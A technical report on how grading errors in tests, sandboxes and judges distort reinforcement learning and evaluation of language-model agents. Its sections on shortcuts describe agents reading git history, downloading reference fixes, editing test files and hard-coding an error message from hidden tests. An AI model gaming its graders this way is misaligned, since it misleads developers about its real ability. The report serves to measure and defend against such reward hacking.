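# Noise in reward and evaluation signals when deployed language-model agents are trained by reinforcement learning

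## How reinforcement learning trains an agent, and what counts as noise

A language-model agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act. It can open files, run commands, query a database or write to a customer, then read the result and choose its next step. Reinforcement learning is one of the main ways developers improve such agents. The agent attempts a task many times, a test or a judge scores the attempts, and training makes the behaviour in the high-scoring attempts more likely. The method is attractive because nobody has to write out the right behaviour in advance, but it depends on the scores, and scores for agents are often wrong. For example, a test suite can pass a broken program, or a server crash can cause a working program to be marked as a failure. Noise here means any difference between the score an attempt received and the score it deserved.

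### From task to release

*LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the whole training cycle for a coding agent. Each task consists of a software repository with a fault, a written description of the fault, and tests that a correct repair should pass. The language model is Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which anyone can download. In reinforcement learning, the model is called the *policy*, a rule that gives each possible next action a probability. The model acts on the repository only through a *harness*, the software that builds its prompts, runs the commands it outputs and keeps the history. Du and colleagues used three existing harnesses (OpenHands SDK, Claude Code and OpenCode) and trained a separate copy of the model in each.

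Every attempt starts in a fresh sandbox, an isolated copy of the repository that the agent can safely break. The agent reads files, edits them, and runs the program until it stops or runs out of budget. One attempt, with all its tool calls and their results, is a *rollout*. The researchers collected eight rollouts per task. All eight start from the same point, but the model samples its actions from a probability distribution, so the rollouts soon diverge.

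Then a *grader* assigns each rollout a score. Here the grader is the test suite, which returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. For a customer-service agent, it might be a program that compares the final state of a database with the expected one. For work that can't be checked mechanically, it is often a *judge*, a second language model that evaluates the result. The training software uses the eight scores to make a small change to the model's weights, and the next round begins with the updated policy.

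From time to time, the developers save the weights as a *checkpoint* and test it on tasks from outside the training set. Du and colleagues used SWE-bench Verified, a public collection of 500 repository problems, and kept its repositories out of training. Under OpenHands SDK, the model solved 64.0% of the problems before training and 70.4% at its best checkpoint. A company with a product would now decide whether to release this checkpoint to users. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes such a product, a model for the company's code editor, which the company tests on its own benchmark, CursorBench. Cursor trained the model by reinforcement learning with the same tools and harness that the deployed model uses.

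### How eight scores become an update

The size and direction of the update depend on each rollout's *advantage*: how much better it scored than the other rollouts on the same task. The formula comes from Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for single-turn mathematics problems and which Du and colleagues carried over to agents:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{s}$$

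Here r_i is the score of rollout i, m is the mean score of all the rollouts on that task, and s is the standard deviation of those scores. Suppose two of eight succeed. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433, so each success gets 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73 and each failure gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. (This version divides by the group size inside the standard deviation, as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) writes it out. Some software divides by one less, which gives +1.62 and −0.54, and *OR Else* (2026) lists this convention among the things that affect the estimate.)

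Training then raises the probability of every token the model wrote in a rollout with a positive advantage and lowers it where the advantage is negative. The push is proportional to the advantage, with a cap on how far a single update can go. Text returned by tools serves only as context. All of the model's tokens in a rollout share one advantage, so in a successful repair a detour through the wrong file gets the same +1.73 as the line that fixed the fault. Over many rollouts, the credit and penalties for such detours should cancel out, because they occur in failures too.

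An agent learns nothing from a group of rollouts with equal scores. If all eight rollouts fail or all eight succeed, each score equals the mean, each numerator is zero, and the update favors no rollout over another. This happens often in agent training. In the OpenHands SDK run, such groups made up 44.7% of the total in the first pass through the tasks and 51.4% in the last, because the improving agent solved more and more tasks eight times out of eight. The share would have been much higher without screening. When Du and colleagues gave a model four tries at each candidate task, it never solved 72.7% of the tasks and always solved 13.4%, so they kept only tasks with one to three successes.

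Since each advantage depends on the mean and spread of the group, one wrong score alters the lesson from all eight rollouts:

| Scores the grader recorded | Advantage of each recorded success | Advantage of each recorded failure |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 8 succeed (correct) | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 3 of 8 (one broken repair passes) | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 1 of 8 (one working repair fails) | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 0 of 8 or 8 of 8 | none | none |

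The advantage of the broken repair that the grader passes rises from −0.58 to +1.29, and the advantages of the two genuine successes shrink by a quarter. The advantage of the working repair that the grader fails drops from +1.73 to −0.38. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, points out that dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the advantages on tasks where nearly every rollout succeeds or nearly every one fails. So if all eight rollouts failed and the grader passes one by mistake, that rollout gets an advantage of +2.65, the largest value a group of eight pass-or-fail scores can give, when the group should have had no effect on training.

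### Kinds of grading error

In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) distinguish the reward the designer intends from the reward the grader gives. The *intended reward* is the score a rollout should get given the designer's goal, and the *recorded reward* is the score it got.

A *false positive* is a failed rollout that the grader scores as a success. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of simulated customer service, gives an example in which a customer wants to return a water bottle. The grader checks that the bottle's return is the only change to the shop's database, and that the agent quoted the customer two particular sums. Shop policy also requires the agent to get the customer's confirmation before processing the return, but the grader doesn't check for this, so an agent that skips this step still scores 1.

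A *false negative* is a successful rollout that the grader scores as a failure. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes tasks in the Terminal-Bench benchmark that ask for a script without saying where to save it. The tests check only one location, so a correct script saved elsewhere fails.

The false-positive rate is the share of failed rollouts that the grader passes, and the false-negative rate is the share of successful rollouts that it fails. J is one minus the sum of these rates, and it gives the share of the true reward difference that remains after grading.

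Someone has to decide what score a rollout deserves. On a flight-booking task, Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the customer a better result than the task's author had foreseen. The grader failed it. That score is a false negative if the aim was to serve the customer, but an airline that wanted the loophole left alone might call it correct.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes errors by what they depend on. A *random error* doesn't depend on the task or the response once the true outcome is given. For example, a test server that drops one connection in fifty, regardless of which repair it is testing, fails 2% of working repairs at random. A *systematic error* depends on some property of the task, the environment or the response. The unstated folder in Terminal-Bench causes a systematic error because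 it always affects the same task and the agents that save elsewhere. Random error rates stay constant through training, but systematic error rates can change because the policy can learn to trigger or avoid the error.

An *exploitable error* is a systematic false positive that the policy can trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. One example for a coding agent is a grader that runs whatever test files it finds in the repository, including ones the agent has edited. Du and colleagues caught agents exploiting their grader this way before they made the sandbox withhold the tests until grading.

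Egashira and colleagues worked with pass-or-fail scores on arithmetic problems. Their definitions apply to agents without change. It is unclear whether the measured effects also apply, because Gupta and Joshi found audits of graders for agents but no training studies of how those graders' errors affect learning.

### The same error in training and in evaluation

During training, scores are used to update the model's weights. An evaluation score changes what people believe about the model, and perhaps what they decide, without changing its weights. The same scoring mistake can therefore do much more harm in one setting than in the other.

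Infrastructure failures can distort both evaluation and training. In one of Du and colleagues' runs, the evaluation score dropped from 0.556 to 0.150. Only 60 of 172 rollouts had reached the tests, and the researchers traced the fault to the task setup, with no sign that the policy had got worse. A team that looked only at the score might have discarded a sound checkpoint, but the researchers could fix the setup and rerun the evaluation. If crashes had instead interrupted some of the rollouts in a training group and those rollouts had been scored as zero, the update would have pushed the model away from whatever it was doing in them, including good work, and rerunning them would not have undone the update. Du and colleagues therefore exclude such rollouts from training. These made up 2.4% of the total under OpenHands SDK, 6.4% under OpenCode and 7.1% under Claude Code.

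If five of 500 evaluation tasks have a loophole in their tests, and the old and new checkpoints exploit it equally often, both scores are too high by the same amount, at most one percentage point, and the difference between them is unaffected. In training, however, a rollout that exploits a loophole gets a positive advantage, so similar rollouts become more common in the next round, and a rare error becomes frequent. If the evaluation tests have the same loophole, the score then rises while the agent gets worse.

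Random errors, by contrast, are a bigger concern in evaluation than in training. Training in the OpenHands SDK run used roughly 65,000 rollouts (2,699 tasks, eight rollouts each, three passes), so scattered mistakes have a good chance of averaging out. A release decision may be based on a single pass through 500 tasks. Even with a perfect grader, the score would shift on a rerun because the agent doesn't act the same way every time.

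### One success, at least one, or all of them

An agent that succeeds in 80% of its attempts may be excellent or unusable, depending on who bears the consequences when it fails. *pass@1* is the chance that one attempt succeeds, which is 80% for this agent. *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which for five attempts is 1 − 0.2⁵, or 99.97%. *pass^k* is the chance that all k attempts succeed, which for five attempts is 0.8⁵, or 33%.

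Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, used pass@k for short programming problems, of which their model solved 28.8% with one sample and 70.2% with a hundred. The measure suits a tool that can test its candidates and discard the bad ones. Yao and colleagues proposed pass^k for customer service, where every customer gets one attempt and the company wants them all to go well. Both measures have unbiased estimators. If c of n attempts at a task succeed, then

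$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}, \qquad \text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

averaged over tasks. Six successes in eight attempts give a pass@2 of 96% and a pass^2 of 54%.

The 99.97% and 33% above assume that every task has the same 80% success rate. An agent that always solves four tasks in five and never solves the fifth scores 80% on all three measures. Real agents fall between these two cases. In 2024 GPT-4o had a pass^1 of about 61% on the retail tasks of τ-bench and a pass^8 of about 25%. If every task had the same 61% success rate, pass^8 would have been about 2%, so much of GPT-4o's success must have come from tasks it solved almost every time.

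Grading errors distort the two measures in opposite directions. If a grader randomly passes 5% of failed attempts, an agent that never succeeds still gets a pass@5 of 23%. If it randomly fails 2% of successful attempts, an agent that always succeeds gets a pass^5 of only 90%.

### Why agents are harder to score than single answers

Agent rollouts are long. *DeepSeekMath* capped answers at 1,024 tokens. In Du and colleagues' OpenHands SDK run, the average response grew over training from 43,500 tokens to 90,900, and from 47 turns to 83. *CWM* (2025), the report on another coding model, allows up to 128 turns. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that errors can accumulate over the turns of a conversation. By simple arithmetic, an agent that has a 99% chance of taking each of 80 steps correctly, and can't recover from a mistake, completes all 80 correctly 45% of the time.

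A rollout, the agent's full attempt at a task, usually gets one score, at the end. Du and colleagues acknowledge that a single pass or fail can't reward steps such as recovering from a mistake along the way. If the rollout is misgraded, tens of thousands of tokens get the wrong training signal at once.

A score depends on the environment as well as the model. The same untrained model solved 64.0% of SWE-bench Verified under OpenHands SDK, 62.4% under Claude Code and 57.2% under OpenCode. Data left over from earlier attempts can also affect the score. In some internal evaluations, Anthropic saw its model Claude gain an unfair advantage by reading the git history (the log of past changes) from previous trials.

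Users also add noise because they rarely write down everything they want. Yao and colleagues had this problem even with simulated customers. If the instruction to the simulated customer left out the preferred payment method, the customer would answer differently from one trial to the next, the database would end up in a different state, and the agent would pass or fail by luck. They rewrote the instructions, running each retail task more than 40 times, until they were confident that only one outcome was possible. Others have since corrected the retail and airline tasks further, and *SEATauBench* (2026) uses the corrected versions. Real customers come with no such instructions, and someone who asks for a cheaper flight may hate stopovers and never mention it. The same booking can therefore deserve a 1 from one customer and a 0 from another.

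## How tests, sandboxes and judges misgrade agents

Errors can enter a score before the agent acts, because the task description may omit something the grader checks. They can also come from the sandbox, the agent's actions, the test suite or judge, and the software that records the result. The evidence on tests and sandboxes comes from coding agents, mostly during evaluation rather than training. The evidence on judges comes almost entirely from single-turn answers, so applying it to agents takes some guesswork.

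### Task descriptions that don't match the tests

Developers usually build coding tasks from the history of a real project. They take the code from before a change, turn the discussion of the change into a task description, and grade the agent with the tests that came with the change. But the project's maintainers wrote those tests to check that particular change, often after a long exchange with other contributors, so the tests can depend on details missing from the description, such as the name of a new function.

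OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) estimates how often this happens in SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark that OpenAI had earlier recommended as the successor to SWE-bench Verified. An automated filter first checked the descriptions, tests and model attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286 as possibly broken. Those 286 then went through two separate reviews. In one, investigator agents examined each task several times inside its repository, where they could run the tests and study how models had failed, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five software engineers judged each task from the description, tests and reference solution before looking at the automated analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its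 recommendation. Neither review covered the 445 unflagged tasks, so both counts miss any broken tasks among them.

Three of the four kinds of flaw that OpenAI describes produce false negatives. An overly strict test requires an implementation detail that the description doesn't specify, so it fails working solutions that are implemented differently. An underspecified description omits a requirement that the hidden tests enforce. A misleading description points the agent toward behaviour that the tests contradict, so an agent that follows it fails. False positives come from low-coverage tests, which check too little of the requested feature and pass incomplete repairs. Low coverage was the problem in 4.1% of all tasks according to the agent review, and the main problem in 9.4% according to the engineers. By either count, most broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro produce false negatives.

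This makes recent scores on the benchmark look suspicious. If agents always failed the tasks with strict tests, missing requirements or misleading descriptions, no score could exceed about 77%, yet OpenAI reports that frontier models' scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Agents must be passing some tests that a correct solution written from the description alone could fail. Some may guess the unstated details from conventions in the surrounding code, and others may have found the original solution, which passes even the strictest tests.

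### Sandboxes that fail correct work

A correct repair can score zero because of a fault in the sandbox. Suppose the agent fixes the bug, but the sandbox lacks a compiled component that the project needs. The test program stops with an import error before running any tests. The grader finds no passing tests and records a 0, as it would for a broken repair. The same happens if the test script tries to download a package and the sandbox has no internet access.

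A broken build usually gives every rollout on a task a score of zero, and a group of equal scores only wastes computing time. An unreliable network connection does more damage because it can cause some correct repairs to fail while others in the same group pass.

Du and colleagues ran into both problems, and four others, while developing LEGO-RL, their training system for coding agents. The rates and defences below are theirs, and the direction of each error follows from how the failure works.

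| Failure | Rate before the defence | Direction of error | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent reads the git history | 4.6–20.5% | False positive | Collapse the history into one commit while the agent works, and restore it before grading |
| Agent downloads the reference fix | 1.9% | False positive | Firewall that the agent can't modify |
| Agent edits the test files | 2.4–19.4% | False positive | Withhold the tests until grading, and undo edits to test files |
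| Grader applies the reference patch | 2.5% | False positive | Remove the affected tasks, and flag any that turn up during training |
| Grader needs the network | No figure | False negative | Package everything the grader needs in advance |
| Repository build is incomplete | No figure | False negative | Stop at once and report a setup failure instead of a zero |

A grader that applies the reference patch tests the project's own fix instead of the agent's, so even an agent that did nothing can pass. A firewall that stops the agent from downloading the answer may also cut off a grader that needs the internet. Correct repairs then fail unless the developers have packaged the grader's dependencies beforehand.

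Du and colleagues caught many of these faults before training. They built the sandboxes for 22,806 candidate tasks and ran the graders, which eliminated 1,125 tasks (4.9%). Other faults appeared only once agents were running. In one run, all 1,024 rollouts ended after a single turn because the software that interprets the model's tool calls was incompatible with the model. The type of fault also depended on the harness. On the same sandbox system, most of the rollouts they discarded under Claude Code had timed out, while most of those under OpenCode had failed during setup.

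### Agents that look up the answer

When a benchmark is made from old bugs, the answers already exist in the project's later history and often on the public web. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a post from Cursor, Jain measured how often agents use them. An auditing agent reviewed 731 attempts at SWE-bench Pro by Anthropic's Opus 4.8 Max without being told which had passed. It found that Opus had located the merged change or the corrected file on the web and reproduced the fix nearly word for word in 57% of the attempts, and had searched the git history for the later commit in 9%. Among successful attempts, 63% had retrieved the fix rather than derived it.

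Jain then repeated the evaluation in a stricter harness, which removed the git history and blocked internet access except for package downloads. Scores fell from 87.1% to 73.0% for Opus 4.8 Max and from 74.7% to 54.0% for Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5.

Retrieved fixes account for about 55 of Opus's 87 points (63% of 87.1), but it lost only 14 points without access to them, so it can apparently solve most of the tasks on which it looked up the answer. The comparison is rough because the strict harness also blocks legitimate uses of the web, such as reading documentation, and because some of the change may be ordinary variation between runs. Jain also warns that the gaps depend on the prompt. For example, agents tried more shortcuts when told to keep working without stopping.

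Whether a copied fix is a false positive depends on what the designer wanted. The code works, and a programmer who found an existing fix would usually be right to use it. But a user's new bug has no published fix, so a score that includes copied fixes is a worse predictor of how the agent will do on it. Other shortcuts are false positives whatever the designer wanted. One agent in Jain's study obtained the hidden tests and hard-coded the error message they checked for.

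Du and colleagues' rates show that agents take such shortcuts in training as well as in evaluation. The problem also extends beyond tasks built from old bugs. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained across 147 environments and lists reward hacks involving leaked reference answers, solutions the agent could recover from the environment, and lookup tables. Gupta and Joshi review a study of tool-using agents in which 13 frontier models exploited script-based graders at rates between 0% and 22.3%.

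### Tests that accept wrong repairs

An agent that never looks for a shortcut can still get credit for a wrong fix if the tests check too little. Such gaps are hard to spot by reading a test suite, so Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, used a language model to search for them. The model received a task from SWE-bench Verified, its tests and the first lines of the reference fix, and had to write patches that passed the tests without solving the problem. Rajan then compared each passing patch with the reference fix, running both on 6 to 12 inputs where their text differed. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, 11 of 49 tasks (22.4%) had a passing patch that behaved differently from the reference. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, the average over three runs was 57.8%. One passing patch set the required variables only for the exact file names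 that appeared in the test.

Different behaviour can still be correct. Counting only inputs that the task description mentions lowers the two figures to 8.2% and 21.8%. The 49 tasks also come from just two projects, astropy and Django.

Ordinary agents get wrong repairs past the tests less often than a deliberate attacker does. Rajan examined patches from SWE-smith, a public collection of agent attempts that had all passed their tests and been used by its developers to fine-tune a coding model. Of 873 patches whose text differed from the reference fix, 19.4% behaved differently from it on a case in the task description. A language model judged most of these differences harmless or unclear, which left 60 wrong repairs, or 6.9% of the 873. With a second model's review, the estimate ranges from 6.4% to 10.5%. The same kind of check found wrong repair rates of 5.4% in R2E-Gym and 2.3% in Open-SWE-Traces,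 two other collections. No person labelled the SWE-smith cases, so these estimates depend on language models' judgments as well as on comparisons made by running the code.

These percentages are shares of accepted patches, whereas the false-positive rate is the share of wrong attempts that pass the tests. Suppose 40 of an agent's 100 attempts pass, 6.9% of those 40 are wrong, and the tests reject no correct attempts. Then about 63 of the 100 attempts are wrong and about 2.8 of them pass, a false-positive rate of 4.4%.

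Adding tests to block wrong patches can cause correct ones to be rejected. When Rajan had a language model write such tests, the reference fix also failed 61.9% of them. Careful manual repair can leave gaps too. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro spent 404 engineer-hours on a second version, repairing or retiring 480 of the 731 tasks, but Rajan's attacker still got past the tests on 23 of 100 tasks sampled from it.

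### Judges that give the wrong verdict

When no test can check the work, developers often write a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria for one task. A judge decides whether the response meets each criterion, and the score is the weighted share of favourable verdicts. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how often judges get these verdicts wrong. They compared each judge's verdicts with the majority vote of three frontier models, using answers by a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to 1,000 medical and 1,000 science questions. The table gives the errors as percentages of all verdicts.

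| Judge | Medical: undeserved credit | Medical: credit withheld | Science: undeserved credit | Science: credit withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.4 | 3.0 | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8 | 3.2 | 5.5 | 2.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3 | 6.8 | 19.8 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1 | 1.0 | 31.0 | 1.5 |

Every judge in the table gave undeserved credit more often than it withheld deserved credit. Mahmoud and colleagues call these figures false-positive and false-negative rates, but each pair adds up to 100% with the share of correct verdicts, so the figures are shares of all verdicts. The rates as this report defines them are higher, because they divide wrongly credited criteria by unmet criteria only, and wrongly rejected criteria by met criteria only. If the answers met half of the science criteria, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 39.6% of the unmet ones and wrongly rejected 8.8% of the met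 ones. J would then be 0.52, compared with 0.76 if the table's figures were used as the rates.

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases from their training runs in which the judge credited a criterion and all three frontier models rejected it. In 36.0% of these cases, the response met only some parts of a multi-part criterion. In 34.6%, the judge credited something the response left unstated. In 29.4%, the response covered a related topic or concept but missed the specific point. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions for both.

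Judges do far worse on borderline criteria. In *RubricEval*, Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected 1,452 hard cases on which four capable judges had kept disagreeing, and used two reasoning models to decide the reference verdicts. They then scored 12 judges by balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on met criteria and its accuracy on unmet ones, for which guessing gives 50%. Scores ranged from 55.65% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 84.81% for OpenAI's o3. This corresponds to a J of 0.11 to 0.70, since J is twice the balanced accuracy minus one. The top score is probably too high, because o3 was one of the two models that decided the reference verdicts. Some of the judges' apparent errors may also be errors in those verdicts, which agreed with human annotators on 85.0% of a sample of 160 cases.

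A judge's accuracy also depends on how the developer prompts it. When GPT-4.1 explained its reasoning, its balanced accuracy was 82.17% if it assessed one criterion at a time and 70.44% if it assessed the whole list at once. Mahmoud and colleagues used the cheaper whole-list method, which may have understated how accurate their judges could be. The choice of judge alone can also change a benchmark result. In a whole-list comparison without reasoning, Pan and colleagues found that the same responses scored 55% under GPT-5.1 and 80% under GPT-4o.

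Neither study covers agents. The closest evidence comes from Rajan, who asked a judge whether newly written tests would catch particular wrong patches, then ran the tests. Even after Rajan discarded the tests that failed the reference fix, 16 of the judge's 42 checkable positive verdicts were wrong. Grading a full rollout is harder, since the judge may need to find one skipped step in tens of thousands of tokens.

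### Rubrics that ask for the wrong thing

A judge can apply a rubric correctly and still reward worse work. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three frontier models compare answers from the medical model they had trained under the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, with answers from the untrained model. The frontier models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they were given the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they were not.

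On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness. They also became less relevant. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics' design encouraged this. In a sample of 500 questions, 90.2% of the rubric weight went to things an answer should contain, and only 8.6% to errors or unwanted content. Listing the facts that a good answer includes is much easier than listing every way an answer could mislead or ramble.

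The preference for the untrained model came from language-model judges, so it doesn't prove that the training made the answers worse for patients or doctors. But the same judges reached opposite conclusions with and without the rubric, and a more accurate judge would not have prevented that.

Agent graders that don't use a judge can have the same fault. In τ-bench's water-bottle task, for example, the program never checks for the customer's confirmation. Fixing this fault means changing the criteria, while fixing a judge's wrong verdict takes a better judge or a better prompt.

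### Errors in recording the score

The last errors happen when software turns outcomes into scores. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks, says that bugs and instability in the services that host models are the biggest source of evaluation errors. It sent the same science questions to nominally the same open models through different hosting companies, retried failed requests up to three times, and scored any remaining errors as wrong answers. Some companies refused requests because of rate limits and others returned empty or truncated responses, which lowered their scores. Epoch AI doesn't normally record such errors as failures, but an evaluation script can easily do so. On τ-bench, the developer MiniMax reported a 23-percentage-point difference between its own interface and the standard one.

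Leaving out the affected tasks avoids false zeros, but the agent's score on those tasks remains unknown. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI once reported results on 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure problems. If a model solved 70% of the 477, its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4%.

Du and colleagues show how recording errors can distort a comparison between agents. They trained four copies of a model on different sets of tasks and evaluated each one during training. Their software recorded a zero for any task on which the harness failed, and this happened more often in some runs than others because the runs placed different loads on the system. At the first evaluation, the four copies were still identical, yet their scores differed by as much as 2.4 percentage points. Counting only the tasks that had run reduced the spread to 0.8 points. Over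 the whole experiment, this correction changed the scores by 0.6 to 5.2 points, enough to hide a training method's effect or make one appear where there is none.

A rollout that runs out of time is harder to classify, because it should score zero if the agent wasted time but not if the server was slow. Du and colleagues count a rollout that reaches its limit on turns or tokens as a valid result, but they exclude timeouts from training.

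### Why error rates change as the agent improves

A grader's error rate depends on both the grader and the responses it grades. A grader makes more mistakes on some kinds of response than on others, and training changes how often the agent produces each kind. Suppose a test suite rejects every wrong patch except those that handle only the exact input used in the test. If 2% of an agent's wrong patches do this, the false-positive rate is 2%. If training raises that share to 40%, the false-positive rate also rises to 40%, even though the tests are the same.

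The false-positive rate can also rise without any shortcut. A weak agent often fails in obvious ways, for example by writing code that doesn't run. As it improves, it makes fewer of these mistakes, and its remaining failures look more like successes. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, a judge without access to reference answers accepted 32% of a weak model's wrong answers and 83% of a stronger model's. False negatives can increase as well. The judge rejected 49.0% of correct answers in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest, so a model that begins to solve harder problems will have more of its correct work rejected. The study compared different models and involved no reinforcement learning.

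To track the judge's errors during training, Mahmoud and colleagues calculated, at every 25th step, the share of its newly credited criteria that all three frontier models rejected. With GPT-4o-mini, the weaker judge, the share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% on medical questions and between 19% and 28% on science questions, with no upward trend. Training with GPT-4o-mini was therefore increasingly reinforcing the wrong things, though this doesn't prove that the judge became less accurate. Once the policy stops making real improvements, mistakes make up more of the new credits even if the judge's error rate stays the same.

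An environment that looked secure with an older model may be easy for its successor to exploit, though the best evidence for this in agents is indirect. Jain's strict harness lowered the SWE-bench Pro score of Opus 4.6 by less than one point, compared with 14.1 points for the newer Opus 4.8 Max. Rajan's stronger attacker likewise beat the tests on far more tasks than the weaker one. However, the drops for GPT models in Jain's runs were generally smaller and didn't grow in the same way.

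Some graders' error rates may stay stable during training. Gupta and Joshi's survey describes another study, on short programming problems with incomplete tests, in which the amount of false-positive reward didn't grow over 800 training steps. They therefore treat it as a hypothesis that error rates change for graders that have a reference answer or test suite. They recommend that developers measure both error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training.

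## What random reward errors do to learning

An agent can't learn to trigger random errors. At moderate rates, these errors mainly weaken the reward signal, leaving a fraction J of it. As long as J is above zero, training usually still improves the agent, but it takes longer and may improve the agent less than accurate scores would have. The mathematics applies to any pass-or-fail score, including an agent's, but nearly all the experiments used short programs or mathematics problems. The only experiment on an agent injected tool failures rather than grading errors.

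### How errors shrink the signal

Let y be the intended reward of a rollout (1 for a success, 0 for a failure) and r the recorded reward. Let a be the false-positive rate and b the false-negative rate. A failed rollout gets a 1 with probability a, so its expected recorded reward is a. A successful rollout gets a 1 unless the grader wrongly fails it, so its expected recorded reward is 1 − b. One formula covers both cases:

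$$E[r \mid y] = a + (1 - a - b)\,y = a + Jy$$

GRPO, the training method introduced earlier, then subtracts the group's mean score m from each score. If ȳ is the share of rollouts in the group that truly succeeded, m has an expected value of a + Jȳ. For rollout i, the subtraction gives

$$E[r_i - m] = (a + Jy_i) - (a + J\bar{y}) = J\,(y_i - \bar{y})$$

Subtracting the group's mean score cancels the false-positive rate that was added to every score and leaves the true difference multiplied by J. Suppose a grader passes 20% of failures and fails 10% of successes, so J is 1 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.7. In a group of two successes and six failures, the expected score is 0.9 for a success and 0.2 for a failure, and the expected mean is 0.375. On average, a success therefore scores 0.525 above the mean and a failure 0.175 below it. With accurate scores these distances would be 0.75 and 0.25, so the errors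 shrink both to 70% of their true size.

These are averages, but the update from any one group depends on the scores that group received. The table repeats the earlier example of one wrong score in a group with two successes and adds the case in which all eight scores are wrong. The last column gives the total advantage of the two genuine successes, which shows how strongly the update favors correct work.

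| Error | Advantages of the two successes | Advantages of the six failures | Net push toward correct work |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1.73 each | −0.58 each | +3.46 |
| One failure passes | +1.29 each | +1.29 for one, −0.77 for five | +2.58 |
| One success fails | +2.65 and −0.38 | −0.38 each | +2.27 |
| All eight scores flip | −1.73 each | +0.58 each | −3.46 |

One false positive weakens the update's push toward correct work by a quarter, and one false negative weakens it by about a third, but in both cases the update still favors correct work overall. Flipping all eight scores exactly reverses the update.

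### What dividing by the standard deviation changes

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the recorded scores, which grading errors change too. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out the combined effect. If the agent's true success rate on a task is p, the grader passes a share q = a + Jp of its rollouts. In a large group, the expected gap between the advantage of a success and that of a failure is then

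$$\frac{J}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

On a task that the agent solves 25% of the time, accurate scores give a gap of 2.31. If false negatives alone lower J to 0.7, the gap falls to 1.84, or 80% of its original size, while if false positives alone do so, it falls to 1.40, or 61%. False negatives make recorded successes rarer, which lowers the standard deviation, and dividing by a smaller number restores some of the gap. False positives bring the recorded pass rate close to one half, where the standard deviation is largest, so dividing by it shrinks the gap further. On a task that the agent solves 75% of the time, the effects are reversed, and false negatives shrink the gap more than false positives do.

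Two graders with the same J can therefore slow training by different amounts, and on hard tasks false positives do more damage than false negatives. The variant Dr. GRPO, which Gupta and Joshi mention in their survey, leaves out the division. The signal is then multiplied by exactly J, whether the errors are false positives or false negatives.

### Learning, drift and learning the wrong thing

From the advantage gap, Rad and colleagues derived an equation for how the success rate on one task changes during training:

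$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta\,\frac{J}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}\,\big[p(1-p)\big]^2$$

Here t is training time and η is the learning rate. Everything on the right except possibly J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction.

If J is above zero, the success rate rises. If J is zero, the grader passes successes and failures equally often, and the update is zero on average. Because each group is small, individual updates are still nonzero by chance, and the policy drifts in no particular direction. If J is below zero, the grader passes failures more often than successes, and training makes the agent worse. A grader with a good J overall can still have a negative J on one task, for example if that task's reference answer is wrong.

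The bracket is zero when the agent never succeeds, since it has no success to reinforce, and when it always succeeds. For any J above zero, the success rate therefore rises to 100%. Rad and colleagues summarize this as "rate, not fate", meaning that noise changes the speed of learning but not its end point. The delay can still be large near the end. Ten times as much training cuts the remaining failure rate by a factor of about 100 with accurate scores, but by only about 10 with any false negatives. When an agent almost always succeeds, accurate scores have a tiny standard deviation, so dividing by it enlarges the effect of each rare failure. False negatives keep the standard deviation from becoming tiny, which removes this enlargement.

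Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on 10,239 Python problems with eight rollouts per problem. They randomly flipped test-suite results, independently for each rollout, and measured pass@1 on 594 other problems after 1,410 training steps. The untrained model solved about 12.8% of those problems. Each figure in the table is an average over five runs.

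| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | pass@1 after training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
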